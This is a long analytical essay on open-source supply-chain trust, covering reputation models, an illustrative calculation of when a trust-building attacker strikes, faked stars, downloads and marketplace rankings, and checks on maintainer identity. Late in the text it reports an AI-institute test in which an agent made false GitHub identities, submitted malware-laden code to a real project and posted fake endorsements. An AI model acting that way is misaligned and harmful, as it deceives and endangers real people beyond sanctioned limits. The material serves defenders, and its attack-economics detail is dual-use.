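Klein and Leffler assume that a cheat can't come back under a new name. On the internet, changing names takes a few keystrokes, and *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models the consequences. In each period, a large population pairs off at random. Two people who cooperate get 1 point each. If one cheats and the other cooperates, the cheat gets 2 points and the partner loses 1. If both cheat, both get nothing. Everyone can see the record attached to a name, but anyone can drop a bad record and return as a newcomer.

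If people trusted newcomers fully, players could gain by cheating and then changing names. A workable rule is for newcomers to "pay their dues" by cooperating with established players, who sometimes cheat them in return. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other stable arrangement does significantly better once a few players are malicious or make mistakes. Honest newcomers are penalized too, although the loss can be small. Under Friedman and Resnick's formula, if newcomers replace a tenth of the players in each period, the loss is about 5% of what full cooperation would give.

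The dues can stay this low because cheating in this game gains only one extra point. In a registry, they would have to match the value of a successful attack, and few honest volunteers would accept dues that high to publish a text formatter. Dues also deter cheating by making it harder to start again, so they do less to deter somebody who plans one large attack and no return. One party can meet them on many accounts at once, particularly if software does the work.

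An entry fee has a related weakness, because it can shut out honest people with little money. In Friedman and Resnick's example, money matters a hundred times as much to poor players as to rich ones, so a fee high enough to deter the rich keeps the poor out. In a registry, the rich player would be a well-funded attacker and the poor one a student with a useful package.

Friedman and Resnick prefer a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier. An intermediary checks who a person is and issues them one name per community, using encryption so that it can't link the name to the person afterwards. If the intermediary could reliably tell people apart, this would stop a known cheat from returning with a clean record, though it wouldn't stop the first attack.

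### Old names for sale

An attacker who doesn't want to spend time building a reputation can buy a name that already has one. *What's in a Name?* (Tadelis 1999) models firms whose only asset is a name that summarises their reputation. If customers can't see changes of ownership, the model always has an active market in names, and it has no equilibrium in which only good firms buy the good names. In *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information* (Tadelis 2001), the price of a name rises after a success and falls after a failure. A good record therefore makes a name more expensive for a hostile buyer but doesn't prevent the purchase.

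Tadelis's assumption that customers don't see sales fits registries fairly well, since WordPress.org didn't tell users about the sale of Essential Plugin. But the bad firms in Tadelis's model are less able, and don't choose to do harm. A hostile buyer might outbid an honest one because it can count on what it could steal through the plugin as well as the plugin's future income.

Prices have been low. They work out at 7.5 cents per installation for Display Widgets and at least 25 cents for Essential Plugin.

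Letting maintainers sell their names gives them a reason to keep those names good until the sale, even when they are about to leave, but it doesn't protect users from the next owner. Filipovich (2000) also found that, in several model economies with imperfectly informed buyers, trade in names doesn't improve what people receive and can make it worse.

### Why a long record doesn't settle the question

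*Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) models a long-lived player, such as a seller, who meets a series of short-lived partners. The seller is either a committed type, which always behaves in the same way, or a normal type, which does whatever benefits it most. Partners see only noisy public signals of what the seller did. The paper proves that if the seller is the normal type, the partners' belief that they face the committed type falls to zero in the long run. At first, this seems to mean that a long enough record always exposes a pretender.

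This happens because the signals are noisy. When a seller has an excellent record, one careless job hardly changes anyone's opinion, because careful work sometimes turns out badly too. The seller loses little from each lapse, so it keeps lapsing until the accumulated signals expose it. If partners could see every action, a single lapse would expose the seller, and fear of exposure could preserve the reputation forever.

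Cripps and colleagues assume that any signal can follow any action, and that enough signals reveal any fixed pattern of behaviour. They also assume that partners have one best response to the committed type, and that the normal type would do better by departing from the committed behaviour. These assumptions fit reasonably well when a maintainer slowly gets careless, since bugs also appear in careful work and users can count them.

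The theorem describes a long con badly. Before the attack release, the attacker does honest work, and the public signals look like those of an honest maintainer. The attack is one large departure that exposes the publisher as soon as somebody notices it. That situation is closer to perfect monitoring with a delay. The theorem also gives no date by which partners learn the truth. Cripps and colleagues point out that a patient enough player can begin with a long stretch of good behaviour.

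One of their suggestions does fit registries. They think a model of lasting reputations needs something that keeps renewing uncertainty about who the player is, such as a chance that the player's type changes. Projects change hands, so a ten-year record may describe someone who left last year.

### A model of the wait

Sobel's enemy and Klein and Leffler's one-time gain suggest a simple model of when a long con should end. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and they don't come from any of the cases. It has four quantities:

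- **Upkeep, c**, is what the attacker spends each month on maintaining the package and answering its users.
- **Reach, X(T)**, is the number of users exposed if the attack release comes out in month T.
- **Gain, g**, is what the attacker makes from each exposed user.
- **The carry-over factor, b**, is what a dollar expected next month is worth today. It combines ordinary discounting with the chance that the attacker remains undetected and still controls the package.

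An attack now brings in g·X(T). An attack next month brings in g·X(T+1), which is worth b times as much today, and the attacker has to pay another month's upkeep to get there. Waiting one more month therefore pays when

b·g·X(T+1) − g·X(T) > c.

Suppose a package gains 1,000 users a month, each user is worth $2, upkeep is $450 and b is 0.95. An attack in month 5 would bring in $10,000. An attack in month 6 would bring in $12,000, worth $11,400 in month 5. Waiting adds $1,400, well above the upkeep, so the attacker waits.

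In month 14, the attacker can take $28,000 at once or wait a month for $30,000, which is worth $28,500 after allowing for the risk of losing it. The extra $500 just covers the $450 monthly upkeep. In month 15, the choice is between $30,000 at once and $32,000 a month later, worth $30,400. The extra $400 no longer covers the upkeep, so the attacker strikes, with 15,000 users exposed. Waiting eventually stops paying because new users add the same $2,000 every month, while the total put at risk keeps growing.

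At the start, the plan is worth about $9,100 after subtracting upkeep and discounting future income. An attacker who could earn more by putting the same effort into stealing accounts would not start it. Buying software that already has users might also be better. At the price per installation paid for Display Widgets, 15,000 installations would cost $1,125, less than three months' upkeep.

The carry-over factor, b, may help explain the hurried end of the XZ attack. The proposed change to systemd meant that an attack a month later might be worth nothing. If Jia Tan knew of the change, b had suddenly dropped, and attacking at once was then the better choice in the model, even with some defects left in the code. This fits Kevin Beaumont's speculation but doesn't confirm it.

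The monthly test can mislead when reach grows in jumps. For example, a package might stay at 1,000 users for a year until a Linux distribution adopts it and raises its reach to 50,000. An attacker who looked only one month ahead would see no growth and strike at once for $2,000. But with the other numbers unchanged, waiting the full year is worth about $49,900. A defender should therefore consider the next large jump in exposure, such as inclusion in an agent's default toolset, as well as last month's growth.

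Reach counts only the users the attacker wants to compromise. The event-stream attacker was targeting the Copay wallet, and the package's other users mostly helped hide the attack. If an attacker wants only one victim, X is zero until that victim installs the package and doesn't grow afterwards, so the attacker has little reason to wait once the package is installed.

### How automation could change the wait

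The table changes one or two numbers at a time. The last column is the value of the whole plan at its start, to the nearest $100.

| Change to the example | Month of attack | Users exposed | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 15,000 | $9,100 |
| Upkeep falls to $50 a month | 19 | 19,000 | $13,700 |
| Upkeep rises to $950 a month | 10 | 10,000 | $4,400 |
| The package gains 3,000 users a month | 18 | 54,000 | $37,500 |
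| The package gains 400 users a month | 8 | 3,200 | $1,200 |
| The package gains 5,000 users a month for three months, then none | 3 | 15,000 | $24,400 |
| Detection risk falls, so b is 0.98 | 38 | 38,000 | $23,200 |
| Detection risk rises, so b is 0.90 | 7 | 7,000 | $4,300 |
| Upkeep falls to $50 and b to 0.90 | 9 | 9,000 | $6,700 |
| Gain falls to $0.80 a user | 8 | 8,000 | $1,200 |

A language model can fix bugs, translate documentation and answer questions for very little money, which makes it cheaper for an attacker to wait. In the example, though, cutting upkeep by almost 90% delays the attack by only four months. Even free upkeep would not delay it past month 19, because by then a 5% monthly risk to the accumulated sum cancels the value of new users. Cheaper upkeep has more effect on the number of long cons, because the plan is worth 50% more and one operator could run dozens at once,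 possibly through AI-run contributor accounts.

Agents that choose packages could lead the attacker to strike later or sooner. If they bring a steady stream of new users, the attacker waits a little longer and reaches far more people. If they all adopt a new package within weeks and its growth then stops, the attacker gains nothing by waiting longer. In the table, the attacker who gains 5,000 users a month for three months exposes the same 15,000 people as in the original example, but a year earlier. A defender who expects every trust-building attack to take as long as the one on XZ Utils would miss this faster attack.

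Detection has the strongest effect on timing. If AI reviewers made it harder to keep up a false identity, b would fall, and the attack would come in month 7 instead of month 15. If AI instead helped attackers look ordinary, b might rise to 0.98, and the wait would exceed three years. In the row with both low upkeep costs and better detection, the attack comes in month 9, so better detection could outweigh nearly free labour. Nobody can estimate the real values of b from a handful of known cases, and these scenarios can't establish whether automation will lengthen or shorten waits overall.

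### What the defender can change

A defender can raise the attacker's upkeep, slow the growth of exposure, improve detection or reduce the gain from an attack. In the example, each of these generally makes the attack come sooner. They still limit the harm, because the attacker strikes when fewer users are exposed, takes less from each or would earn too little to begin. The length of the wait is therefore a poor measure of whether a policy works.

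**Raising upkeep** makes a long con less profitable, but in the example upkeep would have to exceed $1,900 a month, more than four times the original figure, before no attack was worth starting. Imposing that much upkeep on everyone would drive out honest volunteers before it deterred attackers. It makes more sense to raise costs that honest people don't have, such as the cost of keeping several false identities consistent with one another. A one-off fee can stop an attacker from starting, but once paid it has no effect on when the attack comes.

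Users can **slow the growth of exposure** to a new package by refusing packages below a certain age. Suppose every user refused packages less than a year old, and growth then followed the same path as before. The attack would come in month 27 and still expose 15,000 people, but the plan's value at the start would fall from $9,100 to about $800 because the attacker would face an extra year of upkeep and risk. With upkeep at $50, the plan would still be worth about $7,000, so an age rule that deters human attackers could become much less effective if automation makes waiting cheaper. The rule also imposes Friedman and Resnick's dues on every honest newcomer.

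One company's rule will hardly change an attacker's plans, because the company is a tiny share of the package's users. Registries and the makers of popular agents have far more influence, since their defaults determine how quickly a new package spreads. But a company can always limit its own exposure, for instance by capping what it entrusts to any one package, even if no attacker notices the cap.

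**Improving detection** has separate effects before and after the attack release. Before it, scanning the code usually finds nothing, so defenders have to look for false identities, strangers who all push for the same change, or preparatory code. After it, faster detection reduces g because the attacker has less time to take anything. A waiting period for new releases can help, but only if somebody examines them during the wait.

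**Reducing the gain** means limiting what the software can steal. An email tool may need to send from one address but not to read the whole mailbox, and a package under test doesn't need the developer's cloud passwords. In the example, cutting the gain from $2 to $0.80 a user removes almost 90% of the plan's value. A company can do this on its own, without judging anyone's character, and the same restriction limits what someone can do after stealing or buying a trusted name. But its staff have to work out what each tool needs, and they sometimes get it wrong.

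## Check what stars, downloads and rankings are worth

An attacker who waits for a package to grow is waiting for real users. But people and agents choosing software usually see only public counts, which can rise without any new users. How far a count can be trusted depends on which event raises it, who can cause that event, what faking it costs and what traces the faking leaves.

### Stars

Anyone with a GitHub account can star a project by clicking a button, without installing anything. People do it to bookmark a project, support its maintainer or recommend it to followers. An account can give each project only one star, so faking a large number takes many accounts, and merchants sell access to them. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) reports that sellers charged between 10 cents and $2 a star in July 2024, usually with a minimum order of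 50 or 100 and delivery within hours or days. At the lowest price, 2,000 stars, about as many as event-stream had, would cost $200. Some developers also swap stars on exchange sites, and some companies have offered gifts for them, though GitHub forbids all of these practices.

StarScout, a tool built by He and colleagues, looks for fake stars in GitHub's public event records, which hold 326 million stars for July 2019 to December 2024. Throwaway accounts stand out because they star one project, do at most one other thing there on the same day, and never appear again. Accounts that a merchant reuses are harder to spot individually, but they act together. StarScout therefore searches for groups of at least 50 accounts and 10 projects in which every project received stars from at least half of the accounts within a 30-day window. Shared taste can't easily explain why dozens of accounts from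 the same group would star each of ten projects within a month.

The search found six million suspected fake stars, almost five million of them from accounts acting together. Some went to famous projects whose owners probably never asked for them, because accounts for sale also star well-known software to look normal. A few fake stars are therefore not evidence against a project. To find the likely buyers, He and colleagues kept only repositories that had gained more than 50 fake stars in a single month, where fakes made up over half of that month's stars and over a tenth of the all-time total. That left 18,617 repositories and 3.81 million stars.

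StarScout found 81% of the repositories and 76% of the accounts in a malware campaign that security researchers had already documented as using fake stars. False alarms are harder to measure, since nobody outside GitHub can prove that a given star is fake. He et al. instead checked how many of the suspected repositories and accounts had since disappeared from GitHub. About 90% of the repositories and 57% of the accounts were gone, compared with 5% and 4% in random samples. This is good evidence that most of the repositories were involved in some kind of abuse, but weaker evidence that any individual star was fake, because GitHub may have removed many of the repositories for malware or piracy. He et al. also point out that even a tool that was right 99% of the time would wrongly flag about 180 repositories.

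Most of the campaigns did not resemble slow trust-building attacks. Some 84% of the repositories were active for less than ten days, and the deleted ones mostly had names suggesting cracked software, cryptocurrency bots or game cheats. Only 229 had packages in a registry, and 70% of those packages had no other package depending on them. He and colleagues found no sign of anyone using fake stars to win a maintainer's trust. But that is weak evidence that nobody does, because StarScout would probably miss a slow campaign. Accounts act in step mainly when a merchant has promised quick delivery.

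Bought stars attracted real attention only briefly. In the researchers' statistical model, a 1% rise in a repository's fake stars was associated with 0.07% more real stars the next month and 0.03% more the month after. After that, the relationship was slightly negative. The same rise in real stars was associated with 0.36% more real stars the next month, about five times as much. These are correlations, and a careless maintainer might both buy stars and neglect the project. Still, less than two months of modest extra attention would do little to support an attack on the scale of the one on XZ Utils.

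Users can look for signs of fake stars because GitHub publishes the date and account behind each star. They can check whether most of the stars arrived in one burst and whether the accounts have ever done anything else. The security company Socket, which employs one of StarScout's developers, built the detector into its product, which raised alerts for 283 of two million customers' software inventories. Packages with a history of fake stars therefore do get into companies' software, but rarely.

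### Downloads

Anyone can add to a download count without an account, and so can automated systems. npm's *numeric precision matters* explains that the registry counts every package file it successfully serves. A build server that tests software on a fresh machine may fetch the same packages on every run. Mirrors, which keep copies of the registry, fetch each new version once, and research and security robots fetch everything they can. Caches lower the count, because a developer who reinstalls a package usually gets it from their own disk. In 2016 npm estimated that about 66% of installations required no download. The number of users may therefore be far below the count or well above it, and npm recommends treating its figures only as "directional indicators" of popularity.

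In 2013 a PyPI maintainer announced on Python's Distutils mailing list, in *PyPI Download Counts*, that he had removed download counts from the website. He noted that when he last looked, a quarter of downloads had come from one known mirroring script. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads* still defends the decision, partly because a package's popularity doesn't necessarily reflect its quality. PyPI's raw logs are public and show which program made each download. In the guide's example, the standard installer, pip, made 24.3 million of the 26.2 million downloads of the testing tool pytest in 30 days. Counting only pip downloads excludes most mirrors but still includes build servers that use pip.

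Automated copying is a negligible share of pytest's downloads, but it can be nearly all of a new package's. Tenable's *Download pumping* (2026) describes how the security company published test packages on npm that nobody had any reason to use. Each new version drew about 136 downloads, even when only the version number had changed. When Tenable also changed the script that runs at installation, the average rose to 158, presumably because security scanners downloaded those versions more often, which would make a suspicious package look more popular.

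An attacker had already exploited this with an npm package called ambar-src. The publisher uploaded 428 harmless versions in two hours and released a malicious one three days later, by which time the package had more than 30,000 downloads. It eventually reached 724 versions and about 50,000 downloads, or roughly 70 per version. That is half the rate in Tenable's own tests, so bots could account for all the downloads.

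The same arithmetic applies to postmark-mcp. Its 1,643 downloads over about 18 versions average roughly 90 per version, and mirrors and scanners alone could produce that many. The real number of affected organisations may therefore have been a small fraction of Koi's estimate of 300.

Downloads are even easier to fake than stars, because repeatedly fetching a package raises its count. Tenable used an office laptop to drive a test package to 17,000 downloads in about an hour. In 2021, an independent developer obtained nearly a million downloads in a week for a package that nobody used.

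Different ways of inflating downloads leave different traces. Hundreds of versions published in one afternoon are obvious in the release history, but someone who sees only a high version number, a recent release date and a large weekly total will conclude that the project is busy and well liked. Repeated fetching doesn't show in the release history, so it is better to compare downloads with other evidence of use, such as other projects that depend on the package or bug reports from people with a record of other activity. A package with 50,000 downloads and no sign that anyone has had a problem with it deserves some suspicion.

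### Rankings and reviews

A ranking can be no more reliable than the signals it is calculated from, but it can do more damage because it determines what people see. The skill marketplace ClawHub showed the download count beside each search result and listed skills with more downloads higher up.

In January 2026 the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly inflated the download count of his own harmless test skill to more than 4,000, which put it at the top of the chart, according to The Stack's *A backdoor was the most downloaded skill for viral Clawdbot Moltbot*. Developers in seven countries installed it before he ended the experiment. O'Reilly said that the site did not check whether the same person was downloading repeatedly.

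A second demonstration, described in Silverfort's *Hijacking trust*, followed within weeks. The security company read ClawHub's published code and found that the normal download route limited the number of requests and ignored repeat downloads by the same user within an hour. But the code also contained a separate function for raising the download counter, meant only for the site's own software. The developers had declared it public by mistake, so anyone could call it without logging in, with no limit and no check for repeats.

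Silverfort published a skill for managing Outlook email and calendars that also reported each user's name and network domain back to the company. It then inflated the skill's download count by more than 20,000, and within minutes the skill ranked first in its category. Over the next six days, Silverfort recorded about 3,900 executions in more than 50 cities, some of them at publicly traded companies. When asked to find an email and calendar skill, an OpenClaw agent chose this one because it had the highest score, which depended partly on downloads. This was a single trial, and only controlled tests can show how strongly agents in general respond to popularity. Silverfort reported the flaw on 16 March 2026, and OpenClaw's developers fixed it in less than 24 hours.

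The figure of 3,900 counts executions, so one user could appear many times, and automated scanners may have run the skill as well. Silverfort also had no comparison skill with the same description and an honest download count, so nobody knows how many people would have installed it anyway. The company was promoting its own security plugin for OpenClaw. Still, an unknown skill rarely finds users at publicly traded companies in its first week, so the top position very probably helped.

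ClawHub didn't identify the skill as malicious because its data-collection code looked like ordinary usage reporting. Unit 42 later found five malicious skills that had also got past the marketplace's screening. A user who assumes the top result was checked may be relying on screening that missed malicious code.

GitHub's Trending page has been harder to manipulate. He and colleagues linked 18,617 repositories to fake star campaigns and found only 78 of them on that page. Their records cover just five programming languages, so the true number is higher, but GitHub's formula evidently filters out most projects that have stars and little else. He and colleagues suggest also giving more weight to stars from active accounts, or from developers who use the software. That would make each fake star more expensive, but it would also give less weight to stars from newcomers, who have little activity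 to show.

Written reviews and bug reports take more effort than stars, and the accounts in fake star campaigns seldom wrote them. For more than three quarters of these accounts, about 96% of their activity was starring. But these data end in 2024, and a language model can now write a plausible review for almost nothing, so praise from unknown accounts is probably worth little more than a star.

Complaints are more useful. One repository in the study posed as a blockchain application and stole cryptocurrency. At least 109 of its 111 stars were suspected fakes, but someone, apparently a victim, had started a discussion thread warning that it contained malware. An agent that looked only at the stars would have missed the warning. A rival could invent such a warning, but reading one takes only a minute.

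### Fast fakes and slow accumulation

All these manipulations took between a few minutes and a few days, and all were meant to attract users by raising a number first. In a long con, the project already has real users before the attack, so its numbers are accurate. XZ Utils ran on a vast number of Linux machines, and nearly 4,000 packages depended on event-stream. Even a perfect detector of fake stars and downloads would have found nothing wrong with either project the day before its malicious release.

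The numbers are also accurate when an attacker takes over a trusted developer's account, as O'Reilly points out in 404 Media's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*. Checks for fake numbers are therefore useful mainly because they take little effort and stop hurried attackers. A package that passes them probably has real users, but those users may all have trusted an attacker.

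Fake downloads also help an attacker only if real people or agents choose the package because of its download count. A mirror stores the package without using it and has no passwords worth stealing. Researchers can test whether download counts affect what people and agents choose.

### Two experiments with bought popularity

In *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, Shen and Sood (2026) report two field experiments from 2023. For the first, they took 622 new PyPI packages with public GitHub repositories, chose 100 at random, and asked acquaintances to star them. They also bought 50 stars for each of 25 packages among the 100. The sellers' accounts had all been created around 20 April, about three weeks before the purchase, a pattern that a careful user could find.

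Shen and Sood then tracked downloads, leaving out known mirrors and robots. A month later the median package in the untouched group had 84 downloads.

| Group | Packages | Median stars added | Difference in median downloads after a month | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquaintances' stars | 75 | About 20 | +8 | −26 to +42 |
| Acquaintances' and bought stars | 25 | 69 | +14 | −86 to +114 |

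Neither difference is distinguishable from chance, and no effect appeared in the following months. The extra stars didn't bring more code contributions or bug reports. But only 25 packages were in the group with bought stars, so the intervals are very wide. The result is compatible with the stars more than doubling the typical package's downloads or eliminating them. One of the 25 was an official Google package that went on to collect over 500,000 downloads, almost certainly because Google had announced it two days before the experiment began. A single package like that can dominate the average of a small group.

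In the second, much larger experiment, Shen and Sood took a random sample of PyPI packages, kept the 23,916 that had at least five downloads not made by known robots, and used a script to download 4,814 of them 100 times each. Most were little known, with a median of about 20 downloads beforehand. Two weeks later, the median treated package was 83 downloads ahead of the median untreated one, which is roughly what the script had added. The gap didn't widen over six weeks, and if anything shrank slightly. This is a fairly precise finding that, for a typical package, the added downloads had no effect on other downloads.

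The experiment is less informative about rare successes. Average downloads varied so much between packages that it could reliably detect only a change of about 86,000 downloads per package (83% of the mean) or more. If the fake downloads had made a handful of packages popular, the medians would not have moved and the averages would have been too noisy to show it. An attacker may need only one such success, or only one customer. Shen and Sood acknowledge that their experiments couldn't detect effects that small.

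The second experiment is also limited because PyPI doesn't show download counts. A developer looking at one of these packages would have seen the inflated number only by consulting an outside source. The experiment shows that fake downloads don't attract real ones by themselves, but it is much weaker evidence about whether people trust a large number they can see.

This may explain most of the apparent conflict with ClawHub. On ClawHub, the count appeared in the search results and also moved the skill to the top of the list, where people who had never heard of it came across it. In the star experiment the number was visible, but Shen and Sood deliberately added too few stars to get a package onto the Trending page. The stars could therefore influence only people who had already found the repository, and a new package with 84 downloads has few visitors. I expect faked popularity to matter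 most where it changes what people see first, although no experiment has yet separated that effect from the persuasive effect of the number itself.

Another explanation, from Shen and Sood, is that developers have good reason to look past stars, since a bad package breaks their own software and many of them know that stars are for sale. If so, the result may not apply to agents. Shen and Sood note that such scrutiny is largely absent when a language model selects and installs packages with little oversight. Their experiments also date from 2023, covered only Python and used small one-off batches of stars, whereas a commercial campaign can keep adding stars for as long as somebody pays.

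### What popularity can still show

A large number of real users is some protection, because any of them might notice a fault. Suppose each user of a hostile release has a one in 100,000 chance per day of spotting something odd and reporting it. The chance that at least one user reports it on a given day is about 1% with 1,000 users and about 63% with 100,000. These numbers are invented, but they show why a widely used package can be safer than an obscure one even if its maintainer is no more honest.

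The calculation depends on people who run the software and can see the fault. Mirrors add to the download count without running the software, so their downloads don't help anyone spot a slow login or a strange warning. Thousands of copies of one agent may help little more, since they are likely to miss the same things. An attacker can also hide the fault from nearly everyone, as the event-stream attacker did by targeting a single Bitcoin wallet, or leave it inactive for months, as the buyer of Essential Plugin did.

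Popularity figures also cover a whole project, even though an attack may be present only in a particular release. Someone who installs a new version in its first hour gets almost no benefit from the millions who used the previous one. The number of people who have run that exact version, and for how long, is more relevant, but registries' headline totals usually combine all versions.

Real popularity also makes a package a more valuable target. A package with a high star or download count is likely to face more attacks, though clumsy ones are likely to be discovered faster.

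A minimum download count is a poor rule for admitting packages. A threshold of 10,000 a week would have excluded postmark-mcp but admitted event-stream. It would also have rejected most of the legitimate new packages in Shen and Sood's star experiment, and Tenable could have reached it with a laptop in under an hour.

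## Check the maintainer's history and identity

Stars and downloads measure a project's audience. To judge the people who can publish its next release, a user has to check how old their accounts are, what work other projects have accepted from them, who vouches for them and whether anybody knows who they are. An AI agent can fake this evidence or gather it quickly, though it seems harder to fake than a star because a real person usually has to read the work before accepting it. In 2026, one agent collected accepted contributions within two weeks, and another invented people to endorse its malicious code.

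### Account age

An account's creation date proves that somebody had opened it by that day. GitHub and the registries record the date themselves, so an attacker can't backdate it. But an attacker needs almost no skill to open accounts now and leave them idle until they are old, or to buy an old one for a little money.

A minimum account age stops anyone in a hurry, including both of the agents just mentioned, whose accounts were days or weeks old. It would not have stopped Jia Tan, whose GitHub account dates to January 2021, about three years before the backdoored release of XZ Utils (Nealon, 2025, *Beneath the Mask*).

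An account's age also doesn't show who is using it today. In May 2026, Adam Williamson, who does quality assurance for the Linux distribution Fedora, noticed that an established contributor's account was reassigning and closing dozens of bug reports in a way that suggested an AI agent. In messages on Fedora's mailing lists, he traced the first suspicious activity to April, after no activity since January. The contributor replied that someone had stolen his credentials and that he had now recovered his accounts. Williamson noted that this reply didn't read like the contributor's earlier emails, and that the GitHub account it named as official was an hour old.

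Williamson said he couldn't tell whether the contributor was telling the truth, had been running the agent all along, or was still locked out while an attacker wrote in his name. He found nothing outright malicious, but It's FOSS's *An AI Agent Infiltrated Fedora's Bug Tracker and Wreaked Havoc* reports that bad code got into Anaconda, Fedora's installer. The account's age didn't help decide between these three explanations. The sudden change in behaviour after a quiet period was much better evidence that something was wrong.

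### Merged contributions

A merged pull request proves that someone with the right to accept the change did so, usually after reading it. This is fair evidence that the change worked, but it doesn't show who wrote it or what the same account will submit once people stop reading closely. Until recently, imitating a record of merged work took programming skill and many hours.

An account called Kai Gritun showed how quickly a contribution history can now be built. Created on GitHub on 1 February 2026, it opened 103 pull requests in 95 repositories within two weeks. CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026) reports that these led to 23 commits in 22 projects. Apostol's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* reports that the projects that merged its work included Nx, a widely used development tool, and a popular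 plugin for the code checker ESLint.

Kai Gritun was an AI agent, but there was no mention of this on its GitHub profile. Nolan Lawson, who maintains the database PouchDB and works for Socket, found out because the agent told him in an email offering help. In the email, it cited "6+ merged PRs on OpenClaw" as a credential. The agent also advertised paid help with setting up OpenClaw and accepted payment in cryptocurrency, so its owner may simply have wanted customers.

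Nobody reported any malicious code from Kai Gritun, and the projects got working fixes. The case shows only that such a history has become easy to build. The history is also thin, with 23 commits spread over 22 projects, so no project had accepted more than two. None of the reports mentions a project giving the agent publishing rights. Jia Tan, by contrast, concentrated years of work in one project.

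A user can therefore give more weight to a long relationship with one project than to a list of famous names. An attacker then needs more time, but agents can do much of the work. A member of the Anaconda team wrote in the Fedora thread that the agent had at first looked like "a new eager contributor". Its answers had been a little odd but plausible, and it hadn't ignored the reviewers' questions. He thought an automated attempt at an XZ-style attack might look very similar in its early stages.

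The Fedora case also shows how contributions that take little effort to produce can wear down the people who review them. Williamson described a reviewer who objected to an incorrect fix, received generated justifications in reply, and eventually gave in and merged it. That merge reflected the reviewer's fatigue more than the quality of the code.

### Endorsements

A favourable comment proves only that an account posted it. It is useful if the person behind the account is independent of the author and has examined the work, but readers can't tell either from the page. An author who can write in two distinct styles can invent an endorser in a few minutes.

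The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, saw an agent do this in July 2026. The tests used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous cyber activity. The public does not use the models under these conditions.

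AISI tested seven models in 122 runs. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, or about a fifth. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

Gooding's *UK Cyber Test* reports that in the most serious run, which lasted 34.5 hours, Mythos 5 searched the web for terms from the fictional network and found two real developers by coincidence. It wrongly concluded that infecting their software would get it into the simulated network. So it created GitHub accounts under false names, sent their project a bug fix that concealed malware, and wrote to the maintainer under other false names to get the fix merged.

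Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas with no role in the project, warned the maintainer that the code was malicious. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that the agent responded by altering the code and claiming that the harmful part was left over from private testing. It then used a second account to comment as a satisfied user who had reviewed the change and found it helpful. According to The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*, the agent timed these comments to look like independent feedback.

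Demir was right, but he told Reuters that the two accounts' replies made him doubt himself. He settled the matter by running the code in an isolated environment and evaluating it with Claude's help, and the maintainer refused the change. AISI found no real-world harm, but says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

Some features of the test made this behaviour more likely. An error in the instructions led some of the agents to believe that the challenge had no permitted solution, though others misbehaved with correct instructions. Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone or forbidden them to do so. AISI can't say whether the agent knew that it was dealing with real people, or how often such behaviour would occur elsewhere.

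All the activity took place between 25 and 28 July. It is evidence that an agent can create fake people and coordinate them under pressure, but the period is too short to show whether an agent would keep them up for years. Still, a human attacker would no longer need accomplices or much time to press a tired maintainer under several names, as the people signing as Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens did with Lasse Collin.

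### Vouching for newcomers

One response is to ignore praise from strangers. In a contributor-vouching scheme, a newcomer may take part only after an existing member vouches for them, and the project records who vouched for whom. Vouching puts some of the member's reputation at risk. If the newcomer turns out to be hostile, the project can recheck everyone that member vouched for. A project with this rule would have ignored the invented reviewer in the AISI incident.

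Maintainers of a project as large as OpenClaw can't get to know everyone who sends them code. The repository had about 388,000 stars by August 2026, and its maintainers discussed in an interview published by GitHub how a surge of pull requests had made them rethink contributor trust.

But the members who vouch have the same evidence as everyone else. Collin would surely have vouched for Jia Tan, and Dominic Tarr trusted event-stream's attacker enough to hand over publishing rights. Vouching makes snap decisions less likely because the person deciding has a stake in the outcome, but it doesn't help much against an attacker who has done months of good work for that person.

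The scheme can also let one wrongly admitted member bring in many more. Suppose every member may vouch for two newcomers a month, starting immediately. An attacker who gets one account in could control three accounts after one month, nine after two and 729 after six. A project can prevent this by letting members vouch only after a year, or by letting only its maintainers vouch. However, stricter rules keep out more honest people who don't know a member, especially students in countries with few established developers.

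A sponsor's recommendation also shouldn't be enough to give a newcomer publishing rights. A newcomer who can publish can put every user at risk, while one who can only propose changes can do little more than waste the project's time, because someone still has to accept the changes.

### Searching for unusual careers

XZ Utils' project records show that within a year of its first contribution, the Jia Tan account was accepting its own changes without anyone else's review. Nealon tested whether a search of public data could find people like this in XZ Utils and 19 other projects that systemd, the Linux service manager, relies on directly or indirectly.

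In the first search, Nealon looked for people who had merged their own pull requests without review soon after joining. Of 1,996 people who had opened a pull request in these projects, 40 had merged at least one of their own without review. Nealon kept the 19 who had first done so within 24 months of their first commit. Removing people whose first commit was more than four years old left seven, and removing records with impossible or zero waiting times left four.

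The second search flagged anyone who had written more than 5% of a project's commits while being present for less than 20% of its life, with the same four-year limit. It also produced four names, two of which the first search had already found.

| Contributor | First unreviewed merge | Unreviewed merges | Share of commits, and of project's history | What Nealon found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia Tan | After 10 months | 24 | 17.4% in 12.5% | The XZ attacker |
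| A | After 2 months | 43 | 6.9% in 4.7% | Took over after meeting the previous maintainer in person |
| B | After 7 months | 7 | Not flagged | A long-term contributor whose older work used another email address |
| C | After 20 months | 3 | Not flagged | Shares a company email domain with the maintainer |
| D | Not flagged | Not flagged | 7.2% in 16.7% | A listed maintainer with a company email address |
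| E | Not flagged | Not flagged | 18.4% in 18.3% | A listed maintainer and known open-source contributor |

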